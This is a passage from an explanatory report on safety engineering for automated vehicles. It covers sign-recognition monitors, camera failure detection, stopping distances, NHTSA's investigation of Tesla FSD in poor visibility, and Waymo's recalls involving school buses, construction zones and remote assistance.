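Requiring the detector to raise an alarm in three consecutive frames reduces false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on whether errors are independent from frame to frame. If they are, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.0125% and the detector still catches 86% of unknown signs. A million encounters would then produce 125 false alarms and 86 true ones. But if 1 known sign in 100 triggers the detector in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual mounting, those signs alone produce about 10,000 false alarms, over 100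 for each true one.

Groß and colleagues' results show how strong this correlation can be. If errors were independent at 7.89% per frame, at least half of ten frames would be wrong in about 0.05% of approaches. The most common answer was wrong in 3.69%, more than 60 times as often. Multiplying the frames' uncertainties is therefore dangerous. If each of ten frames had a 5% chance of error, multiplying would give a one in ten trillion chance that all were wrong, even though the same mud may cover the sign in every frame.

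Waiting for more frames still helps, because the car gets a closer view. Slowing from 120 to 60 km/h takes 139 metres when braking at 3 metres per second squared. A car that first detects a roadworks sign at 200 metres can therefore collect frames for another 61 metres, or 1.8 seconds, before it has to brake, but braking gently would leave no time to wait.

### What the car should do with "I do not know"

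The car has four main options, and a false alarm costs much more with some than with others.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A short delay, and traffic behind has to brake | The sign requires a full stop or a different route |
| Assume the stricter sign | A longer delay or a needless stop | Neither reading is stricter, as with "keep left" and "keep right" |
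| Check a second channel | Almost nothing for a map, more for a remote assistant | A new sign isn't on the map, or the assistant answers too late |
| Stop | A long delay and a risk of a rear-end collision | There is no safe place to stop |

Checking the map takes so few resources that the car can do it at every alarm. A match with the map can confirm a doubtful stop sign, but not a doubtful roadworks speed limit. If the car is unsure of a roadworks limit, it should assume the lowest plausible one until it has better evidence. If it can't tell a stop sign from a yield sign, it should prepare to stop.

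Slowing from 120 to 60 km/h for a kilometre adds about half a minute to a journey. At 526 false alarms for each true one, the total delay is about 4.4 hours per unknown sign caught, which may be acceptable if the sign protects roadworkers. Stopping, however, can cause a collision. If one needless stop in 10,000 caused a serious collision (an invented figure), 526 of them would carry a 5% chance of one. Stopping at every alarm would then make sense only if ignoring an unknown sign were at least as likely to cause a serious collision.

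A graded response lets a vehicle avoid taking the most drastic action at every alarm. In Arshadizadeh and colleagues' simulated convoy, a probabilistic model combines the SafeML alarm with speed, distance and sensor quality. It assigns probabilities to six states, from normal driving to a fallback with reduced automation. Despite this graded design, the system's reaction to SafeML was close to all-or-nothing. In one comparison, the alarm raised the probability of the most severe state from 4% to 54%, although speed and distance were normal. Alarms on correctly read signs had the same effect.

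For the roadworks sign, the car could stop accelerating at the first alarm, check the map, and brake towards 60 if the doubt remains at 139 metres. It could cancel the response if a reading from a closer frame met the required bound. Farhad and colleagues suggest that their continuous estimate would also let developers set stricter thresholds in sensitive places, such as near schools.

### Evidence for the monitor

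If the planner treats the absence of an alarm as permission to drive, the safety case has to assess the monitor separately. The most important measure is how often the recogniser is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. If the recogniser misreads 1 sign in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of those errors, 1 sign in 20,000 is misread without an alarm. Developers have to measure the 95% on the recogniser's real errors. A result on artificial fog or on destination signs is a poor substitute, because the most dangerous errors may look ordinary.

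To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of the model's errors, a test needs 59 independent errors, and the monitor must flag all of them. If the model makes 1 error per 1,000 sign encounters, collecting 59 errors takes about 59,000 encounters. The developer has to fix the alarm threshold before the test, count an alarm as a success only if it leaves time to brake, and report false alarms from the same encounters. The developer also needs to report separate results for the conditions in which the car relies most on the monitor.

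Nearly all of the sign experiments described here began with a picture already cropped around a sign. A monitor that only checks how signs are classified can't flag a stop sign that the recogniser never found, so even a perfect one would not reduce the 0.49% detection failure rate that Lazar and colleagues reported. Catching those misses requires another source, such as a map, or a separate check on whether the camera can see well enough to find signs.

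The monitor may also share the recogniser's weaknesses. Farhad and colleagues' version takes its features from the recogniser's own last layer, so if those features make a sign resemble an ordinary 120 limit, the monitor may fail to flag it. A crashed monitor also raises no alarm. In a safer design, the monitor regularly sends a message confirming that it has checked the current picture, and the planner treats a missing message as an alarm. Developers have to recalibrate and retest the monitor whenever they retrain the recogniser.

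## Failed or blinded cameras and the safe stop

When mud covers the lens, the recogniser may find no signs, and a monitor that checks its outputs then has nothing to check. The ADS needs a separate function, degradation detection, that detects when a camera has failed or its view is too poor to rely on. The ADS must then bring the car to safety with whatever sensing is left, and any delay in detection uses up road that the car may need for braking.

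### How a camera fails

| Fault | What the ADS receives | One way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead camera | No picture, or a black one | A timer raises an alarm when no new frame arrives |
| Frozen frame | A sharp but old picture | The camera numbers its frames, and the number stops rising |
| Lost calibration | A sharp picture from a slightly wrong angle | Software compares the horizon and lane lines with the car's direction of travel |
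| Dirt | Dark or smeared patches | Part of the picture stays the same while the car moves |
| Water or ice | Blurred or distorted areas | Sharpness falls in parts of the picture |
| Glare | White areas with washed-out surroundings | Too many pixels reach full brightness |
| Fog, dust or smoke | A pale picture that hides distant objects | Contrast falls with distance, or radar detects a vehicle that the camera does not |
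| Timing or computing fault | A sharp picture that arrives late, or no result | Every processing step has a deadline |

A dead camera is easy to detect. At 30 frames a second, a timer can raise an alarm after three missing frames, or a tenth of a second. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 2.5 metres in that time. Dirt takes longer to detect, because the software has to check that a dark patch stays in place while the surroundings change. For glare and fog, engineers also have to choose how bad the picture must be before the software raises an alarm. If they set it to respond to milder glare or fog, real alarms come sooner but false alarms are more common.

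Frozen frames, lost calibration and late processing are harder to notice because the picture still looks good. If the picture freezes on an empty road, it won't show a stop sign even as the car approaches one. A frame counter reveals the freeze if the camera writes the number into each picture, but not if the receiving computer adds it, because the computer gives the old picture a new number. Identical pictures also suggest a freeze, since electronic noise makes even two pictures of a still scene differ slightly.

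If a knock turns the camera by one degree, a sign 200 metres away appears 3.5 metres to one side, about the width of a motorway lane. The ADS may then assign the sign to the wrong lane even if the recogniser reads it correctly. A half-second processing delay causes a similar error along the road, because a car travelling at 25 m/s is then 12.5 metres closer to the sign than it calculates.

A working camera can fail to capture a lit LED sign. These signs flash faster than people can see, and a short exposure can fall between flashes. Image Engineering, a company that tests cameras, describes a traffic sign that is lit in one picture and gone in the next. Motorway authorities often display temporary limits on LED signs, and a sign photographed between flashes looks like one that is switched off. The ADS has to combine several frames before it concludes that no limit applies.

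Developers can also train the recogniser to cope with bad pictures. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 kinds of camera failure, including ice, condensation, a broken lens and the loss of colour. They applied 103 variations of these failures to pictures of German, Belgian and Italian signs, and trained three networks with and without the altered pictures. The networks trained on altered pictures were far more accurate on damaged pictures. They also did better on clean ones, with errors on the largest of the three test sets falling from 82 to none in 12,570 pictures.

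The result is encouraging for known faults, but the test used the same 103 variations as the training. Atif and colleagues also sorted the signs into only nine groups, such as blue rectangles and white circles, so the networks probably didn't have to distinguish a 60 limit from a 120 to get a perfect score. A recogniser that tolerates dirt doesn't necessarily detect that the lens is getting dirtier, so the car still needs a check that warns the ADS before the image becomes unreadable.

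### The distance lost to a late alarm

A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay t, at a constant rate a, stops in a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a.

A car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² takes 104 metres to stop. If the view deteriorates and the ADS doesn't detect it for 2 seconds, the car travels another 50 metres before braking and needs 154 metres in total.

In fog, a car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its camera can detect an obstacle. If that distance is 80 metres, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is v = −at + √(a²t² + 2a × 80), where a is the braking deceleration and t is the delay before braking. With a deceleration of 3 m/s² and a delay of 2 seconds, this is 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h. A car that stayed at 25 m/s (90 km/h) would have 30 metres left when it began to brake, and would hit the obstacle at about 76 km/h.

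| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed with 80 m of visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 79 km/h |
| 1 second | 69 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 60 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 47 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 26 km/h |

Eliminating the 2-second delay would raise the safe speed by 19 km/h. Braking twice as hard, at 6 m/s², would raise it by only 16 km/h and would give the driver behind less time to react. Developers therefore have good reason to measure detection time as carefully as braking performance.

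The same calculation applies to a stop sign that the recogniser first reads from 80 metres. In fog, it will probably read the sign later than it would detect a car, because the letters are smaller, so the safe speed near junctions is even lower. At roadworks, a car that has already slowed to 60 km/h for the fog will comply with a temporary 60 km/h limit even if the recogniser misses the sign.

### Handing over or finishing alone

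A takeover request at level 3 adds a person, who may be able to choose a better place to stop or wipe the camera clean. But UN Regulation No. 157 allows that person at least 10 seconds to respond, except after a severe failure, and at 25 m/s the car travels 250 metres in that time. Even at 60 km/h it travels 167 metres, about twice the distance it can see in the fog example. So the car has to slow down at once and keep braking for whatever appears, using the camera whose poor view caused the request. The person may not see much better, since fog hides the road from people too and low sun can dazzle them as they look up.

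At levels 4 and 5, nobody will take over, so the car has to keep enough sensing, computing, steering and braking to finish the manoeuvre. A stop from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 8.3 seconds and covers 104 metres. If all the forward cameras fail at once, the last picture may show only 80 metres of road, so the car will not have seen the final 24 metres of its stop. Steering from that last picture is also inaccurate. A heading error of half a degree moves the car 0.9 metres sideways over 104 metres, which is enough to put a wheel over the line in an ordinary motorway lane.

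Duplicate equipment is the usual protection. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* reviews remedies for problems such as blur, condensation and broken lenses, and finds that none of them works when a sensor fails completely. A second camera needs its own power supply, cable and computer so that one blown fuse doesn't disable both. The brakes and steering need backups for the same reason. Engineers can test this on a track by disconnecting one component at a time while the car drives at full speed, then measuring how far it travels and checking whether it stays in its lane.

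Two cameras of the same design can still fail for the same reason. In October 2026 Land Rover recalled 93,997 Range Rovers in the United States because water can collect around the rear-view camera and leave a distorted picture or none, according to SlashGear's *The Tiny Flaw Behind Land Rover's Huge 90,000 Vehicle Recall* (2026). Land Rover estimated that all of them had the drainage flaw. It had received 2,295 claims and field reports involving camera replacements since August 2022, but opened its investigation only in July 2026. A driver using one of these cameras to reverse can see that the picture is bad, but in a driverless car software would have to make that judgement.

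### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA has spent two years examining how well Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects when its view is poor. FSD is a level 2 system that a human driver must supervise, so the crashes under investigation are not failures of driverless cars.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. By the time the agency closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine incidents, including one death and, in a separate crash, one injury. That same day it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last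 step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the warning came late or not at all. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

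Tesla introduced its degradation detection in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA expressed concern about both the original system and the updated one, and added six more incidents for study. The agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

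Nine crashes can't provide a failure rate. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. On the other hand, an investigation that starts from crashes leaves out every occasion when the system detected fog and warned the driver in time.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then how long it takes to issue an alert and to disengage. It also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use both sets of figures to calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the fog example.

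NHTSA also asks what changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards. It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requests everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents aren't public, so it can't yet count as evidence for radar.

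Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and false alarms. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way, and by late November neither a reply from Tesla nor an outcome appeared to be public. Much of the reply may stay private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret "in perpetuity", saying that competitors would benefit from them.

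The part of this investigation about detection applies fully to a driverless car, though the part about alerts has little bearing because there is nobody to alert. If an ADS doesn't recognise that glare has blinded its cameras, it won't slow down or begin its fallback. A warning immediately before impact is late for an attentive driver and of no use to a car that needs 104 metres to stop. NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether there is a defect, and its documents don't mention missed signs, but a camera that can't make out the vehicle ahead is unlikely to read a sign beyond it.

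Tesla now operates cars without a driver too. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no brake pedal or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe an image-processing network that FSD shares with Tesla's Robotaxi service. The notes also claim better detection of road signs and better speed handling in bad weather, but include no test data for either. The shared network gives an assessor a reason to ask for the driverless cars' detection times, although those cars may not have the weakness under investigation because their cameras, safeguards or weather limits may differ.

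### Lidar, radar and maps

A second channel could help with signs by supplying what the camera missed or by revealing that the camera is missing things. Lidar can find signs by the light their coating reflects, but reading them is much harder. If a lidar's beams are, for example, 0.1 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 200 metres, so only about two hit a sign 75 centimetres wide. At 48 metres, about nine beams fall across the sign. That might be enough to distinguish an octagonal stop sign from a triangular yield sign, but hardly enough to distinguish a speed limit of 60 from one of 120.

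Radar can't read the painted face of a sign either. It may detect the metal plate, but it also detects posts and guard rails. In fog, radar is mainly useful for measuring the distance and speed of vehicles that the camera can't see, so a car with radar may miss a roadworks sign and still avoid a stationary lorry beyond it.

A map can hold the meaning of every permanent sign, including one that snow has covered or a lorry has knocked over. It can also help test the camera. If the map shows four signs on a stretch of road and the recogniser reports none, a camera fault is more likely than the loss of all four signs. If a recogniser normally misses 1 mapped sign in 200 and its misses are independent, it would miss two in a row by chance in about 1 in 40,000 pairs. At 10 signs an hour, however, the car drives for an average of 6 minutes between the first sign and the second. This check therefore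 suits a lens that gets dirty slowly, but it is too slow for sudden glare.

A live traffic service may supply temporary limits that are missing from the map if the roadworks crew reports each change promptly. If the camera fails after the car has read the roadworks sign, the safe choice is to keep to 60 km/h until a reliable source confirms that the roadworks have ended, since the car may miss the sign that cancels the limit. If the camera fails before the car reaches the sign, the map will still show 120 km/h, and the ADS should treat that as the maximum for good conditions.

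A car also needs its position to use a map. Some cars find their exact position by matching camera images to landmarks on the map, so they may be unable to use it when glare blinds the camera. Satellite positioning and wheel sensors can help for a while, but their errors may be large enough to put the estimated position on the wrong side of a junction.

Lidar and cameras share weaknesses because both rely on light. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) uses a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for these weaknesses, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each property of a system. For example, "more" light means a source that saturates the sensor. Five experts produced a list of 136 lidar hazards, each linked to a known camera hazard. One that is especially relevant to road signs is that a highly reflective surface can appear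 surrounded by false copies of itself in the lidar data.

They then searched about 41,000 frames of Audi driving data for pictures with poor visibility, and people checked the lidar data recorded at the same moments.

| Camera problem | Frames with a confirmed problem | Lidar also strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 4 (0.1%) |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 181 (29%) |
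| Underexposure | 94 | 14 (15%) |

Lidar was nearly always usable when the camera was overexposed, but spray or fog often badly affected it. Zendel and colleagues found that spray from cars on wet motorways removed parts of the road and other vehicles from the lidar data. Dark objects, including black signs, also left gaps. The overexposure result probably overstates lidar's reliability, because in most of those frames the bright area was sky without the sun in view. Successive frames also show the same spray, so the percentages shouldn't be used directly in a safety case. But they show why developers have to measure joint failures separately in each kind of weather, since a backup that works in glare may fail in spray.

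### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The best argument for using cameras alone is that road authorities design signs to be read by eye. Lidar and radar can't replace the camera's reading of a speed limit, so a developer might do better to spend money on better cameras and more training pictures than on extra sensors. Extra sensors also need wiring and calibration, and their readings can conflict. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks.

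Musk's claim about noise can be true, depending on how the software combines the sensors. If a camera's distance estimates are typically 2 metres out and a second sensor's are 4 metres out, with independent errors, a plain average of the two is typically 2.2 metres out, which is worse than the camera alone. If the software instead weights each estimate by the inverse of its sensor's squared error, the combined error is 1 / √(1/2² + 1/4²), or 1.8 metres, which is better than either sensor alone.

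If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the combined estimate is off by 8 metres with the old weights and by 3.7 metres with weights that reflect the fog. The second sensor therefore gives its full benefit only if the ADS detects that the camera has deteriorated. Adding a radar makes that easier to detect, because a disagreement between the two sensors is itself a warning.

Test results give some support to both camera-only systems and mixed sensors. The experiment by Atif and colleagues suggests that training can make a recogniser that uses only a camera much more tolerant of dirt, blur and electronic faults. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If that holds up in tests, it would weaken one of the main arguments for lidar. NHTSA has asked for the tests, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment*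 (2025), Tesla sought to keep its presentation on the technique private. Lidar almost always kept working when camera frames were overexposed, which favours mixed sensors, but the spray results count against relying on lidar in the rain. Qualcomm's camera-and-lidar system also failed to detect about 1 sign in 200.

These experiments tested different things, so they don't show which design is safer. A fair comparison would use the same car on the same approaches, with the extra sensors switched on and off, and count both missed hazards and needless braking. Tesla may already have similar data, because it removed radar from cars that were otherwise much the same. NHTSA's requests to Tesla include any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, and comparisons between versions.

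The case for using cameras alone is fairly strong for reading signs, provided that a map or traffic service covers some of the misses, but it is weak for stopping safely after the cameras fail. A car with only cameras has to finish its stop using cameras, and fog or low sun can affect all the forward-facing ones at once. A driverless car therefore needs at least one forward sensor that works on a different principle, unless its developer can show that the car detects such conditions early enough to slow down first.

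### Where to stop

Stopping in the lane needs the least from a damaged car. It takes 8.3 seconds from 25 m/s and requires no lane change, so it may be the only choice if most sensors have failed. The danger is then a collision from behind. A driver approaching at 120 km/h, without having slowed for the fog, sees the stopped car from 80 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², that driver needs 129 metres to stop and hits the car at about 95 km/h.

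Continuing slowly is much safer in that situation, provided the car can still see well enough and its view does not get worse. If the car moves at 60 km/h, the driver behind only has to slow to that speed, and the gap shrinks by 45 metres as they do. That speed is also within the safe limit for 80 metres of visibility. A frozen camera rules out continuing unless another sensor can do the same job, but glare may end within a few seconds, at the next bend.

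Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car needs more from its sensors, and for longer, than when it stops in its lane. It has to check the neighbouring lane, find an unobstructed shoulder and recognise where the shoulder ends. If the nearest safe place is 500 metres away and the car drives at 15 m/s, the backup equipment has to work for 33 seconds, four times as long as for a stop in the lane. A developer who claims in the safety case that the car pulls over needs test results for that whole period, with the main cameras switched off and traffic alongside.

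The three responses can be used in sequence. At the first sign of trouble, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) can brake to 60 km/h in 2.8 seconds. If the view recovers, the false alarm has done little harm. If it doesn't, the car can head for a shoulder while its sensors still allow it, and stop in the lane only when they don't. The ADS should choose a stopping place before anything goes wrong and keep updating it from the map, because a blinded car would struggle to find one.

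Some places are too dangerous for an automatic stop. If the camera fails 20 metres before a stop sign at 50 km/h, the car can still stop at the line by braking at 4.8 m/s², provided the sign is on its map or was detected in an earlier frame. If it brakes gently instead, it will stop in the junction, across the path of other traffic. At roadworks with narrow lanes and no shoulder, a stopped car may block an ambulance, or its passengers may be tempted to climb out beside moving lorries. If one working sensor can still detect workers and barriers, crawling to the end of the works is probably safer. If none can, the car has to stop where it is, switch on its hazard lights and call for help.

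## What driverless cars in service have shown

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business, and its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. They seem to crash much less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed motorway lanes. The best-documented failures involve signs and signals that the cars had to read and obey, though not ordinary stop signs or speed limits.

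### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. This stop sign moves with the bus, so an ADS can't have it on its map.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

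The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 more cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In a letter of 20 November, the district said that five of the incidents happened that month after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo was installing the update between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

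On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The violations continued, and Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. Federal investigators added another Austin case, from 25 March, to their inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

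On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

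Without that total, the agency's statement doesn't show whether the update helped. The first known incident was eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query came almost a year after the update. If there were 15 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 25 in the next 51 (invented figures), most would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. The real change could be larger or smaller, and a proper comparison would also have to allow for school holidays and fleet growth.

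Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and a law that allows a penalty. The period since March includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run. The absence of citations is consistent with a real improvement, but separate counts of the stopped buses that the cars passed and those they waited for would be much better evidence.

### A signal detected but not obeyed

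The main problem in autumn 2025 seems to have been how the cars' software decided when to move, rather than their cameras. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that Waymo filed with NHTSA in 2025, the cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then moved off before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo had programmed the cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it move.

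That feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo installed it widely in mid-September. The new software sometimes treated a bus that was waiting for children as if its driver intended to drive on.

A test of the recogniser would have counted many of these encounters as successes, because the car detected the bus and began to respond correctly. Similarly, an ADS could read an ordinary stop sign, stop at the line, and then enter the junction too early because another part of the software prioritised clearing the road for a vehicle behind. Because a car can read a signal correctly and still disobey it, a developer has to test the whole encounter, up to the moment when the car may legally proceed.

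Atlanta's count of nine violations began in May 2025, before the release that Waymo blames. Any of the nine that happened before September must have had another cause. At least one later violation, in Austin, happened because a remote employee gave the car a wrong answer.

### Closed lanes, floods and hand signals

Waymo's trouble at motorway roadworks is closer to the temporary speed limit example. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Here Waymo does say that recognition failed, but not whether the cars failed to detect the signs or misinterpreted them.

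Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the recall report, the cars prioritised hazards wrongly, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that prioritised wrongly might have detected the cones but treated another hazard as more important. A passenger in one of the May incidents said that there were construction signs and lights and that the car sped up (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

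Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures, which gives the car a second source of information when the camera misses a sign. It began to resume motorway service on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed motorway lanes. Waymo changed where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent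 hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a car that tried on 6 November to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo stopped driverless motorway service in other states as well. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand.

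The recall for hand signals followed a collision on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Tiền Phong reports that the automated driving system had read the signal correctly but stopped applying it once the officer was out of view. A car must likewise keep applying a temporary speed limit after it has passed the sign.

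| Case | Did the ADS detect the signal or hazard? | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, the cars slowed or stopped | The software gave priority to getting out of the way |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car stopped but asked for confirmation | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No, according to Waymo | The cars did not recognise the closure signs |
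| Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | Unclear | Wrong priorities, failed recognition, or both |
| Officer's hand signal, May 2026 | Yes, the car stopped | The car did not keep to the instruction when it lost sight of the officer |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Press accounts say the cars failed to identify some closures | Waymo had not finished the remedy |

On faster roads, a Waymo car might also detect a flooded lane that could be impassable but slow down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better sign recognition would have prevented some of the violations in these recalls but not others. The recalls cover only problems that somebody found, so they can't show what share of failures begins with the cameras.

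### When the car asks a person

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, has examined one Austin case in detail. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus.

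NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the assistant replied. There was no crash. The report is preliminary and does not include a probable cause or an explanation of the assistant's error. The full investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January.

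Under SAE's definitions, the car was still operating at level 4, because the human assistant only advised it. The car had already stopped and could have stayed there without an answer. It had no human fallback in SAE's sense, but its decision to pass the bus depended on the assistant's answer.

A driverless car may need a remote assistant's help to be safe, or only to continue its trip. If the car stays stopped whenever an answer is late or missing, losing contact only causes a delay. But a wrong answer can still make a stopped car do something dangerous, so the safety case has to cover the assistant's errors even when the assistant is not counted as part of the fallback.

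Suppose a car asks an assistant for help in 1 of every 100 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the assistant wrongly says that the signals are off in 1 of every 100 answers (both figures are invented). If the car always follows the answer, it passes the bus because of this error in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the product of the two rates. To reduce that to 1 in a million without the car asking less often, the assistant could make this error only once in 10,000 answers. It would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row to support that error rate with 95% confidence.

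The operator has to measure e on the questions that cars send, which are likely to be harder than ordinary scenes. If glare hides the bus's lights from the car's software, it may also hide them from the assistant, because both rely on the same camera picture. The operator could add recorded questions with known answers to the assistants' normal work. It should record their errors by time of day, workload and type of question, and check whether the wording affects the answers. For example, asking whether the car may proceed could produce different mistakes from asking whether the lights are flashing.

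Evidence about the data link should include delays, lost connections and picture quality throughout the service area. If video takes half a second to reach the assistant, the assistant takes 5 seconds to answer and the reply takes another half-second, the answer describes the scene as it was 6 seconds earlier. The bus driver may have switched on the lights since then. A safer car would check the scene again before moving. It would wait if the assistant said the signals were active, but would require further evidence before acting on a "no". This would cause some needless waiting.

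The operator also needs enough assistants for peak demand. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, the requests occupy about 8 assistants. If a power failure makes every car send 12 requests an hour, they occupy 100. The failure could weaken the mobile network at the same time. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco because they couldn't handle the unlit traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

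In its June remedy for roadworks, Waymo increased its use of remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. This may help a car leave the zone, but it also makes the safety argument depend more on the assistants' reliability. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

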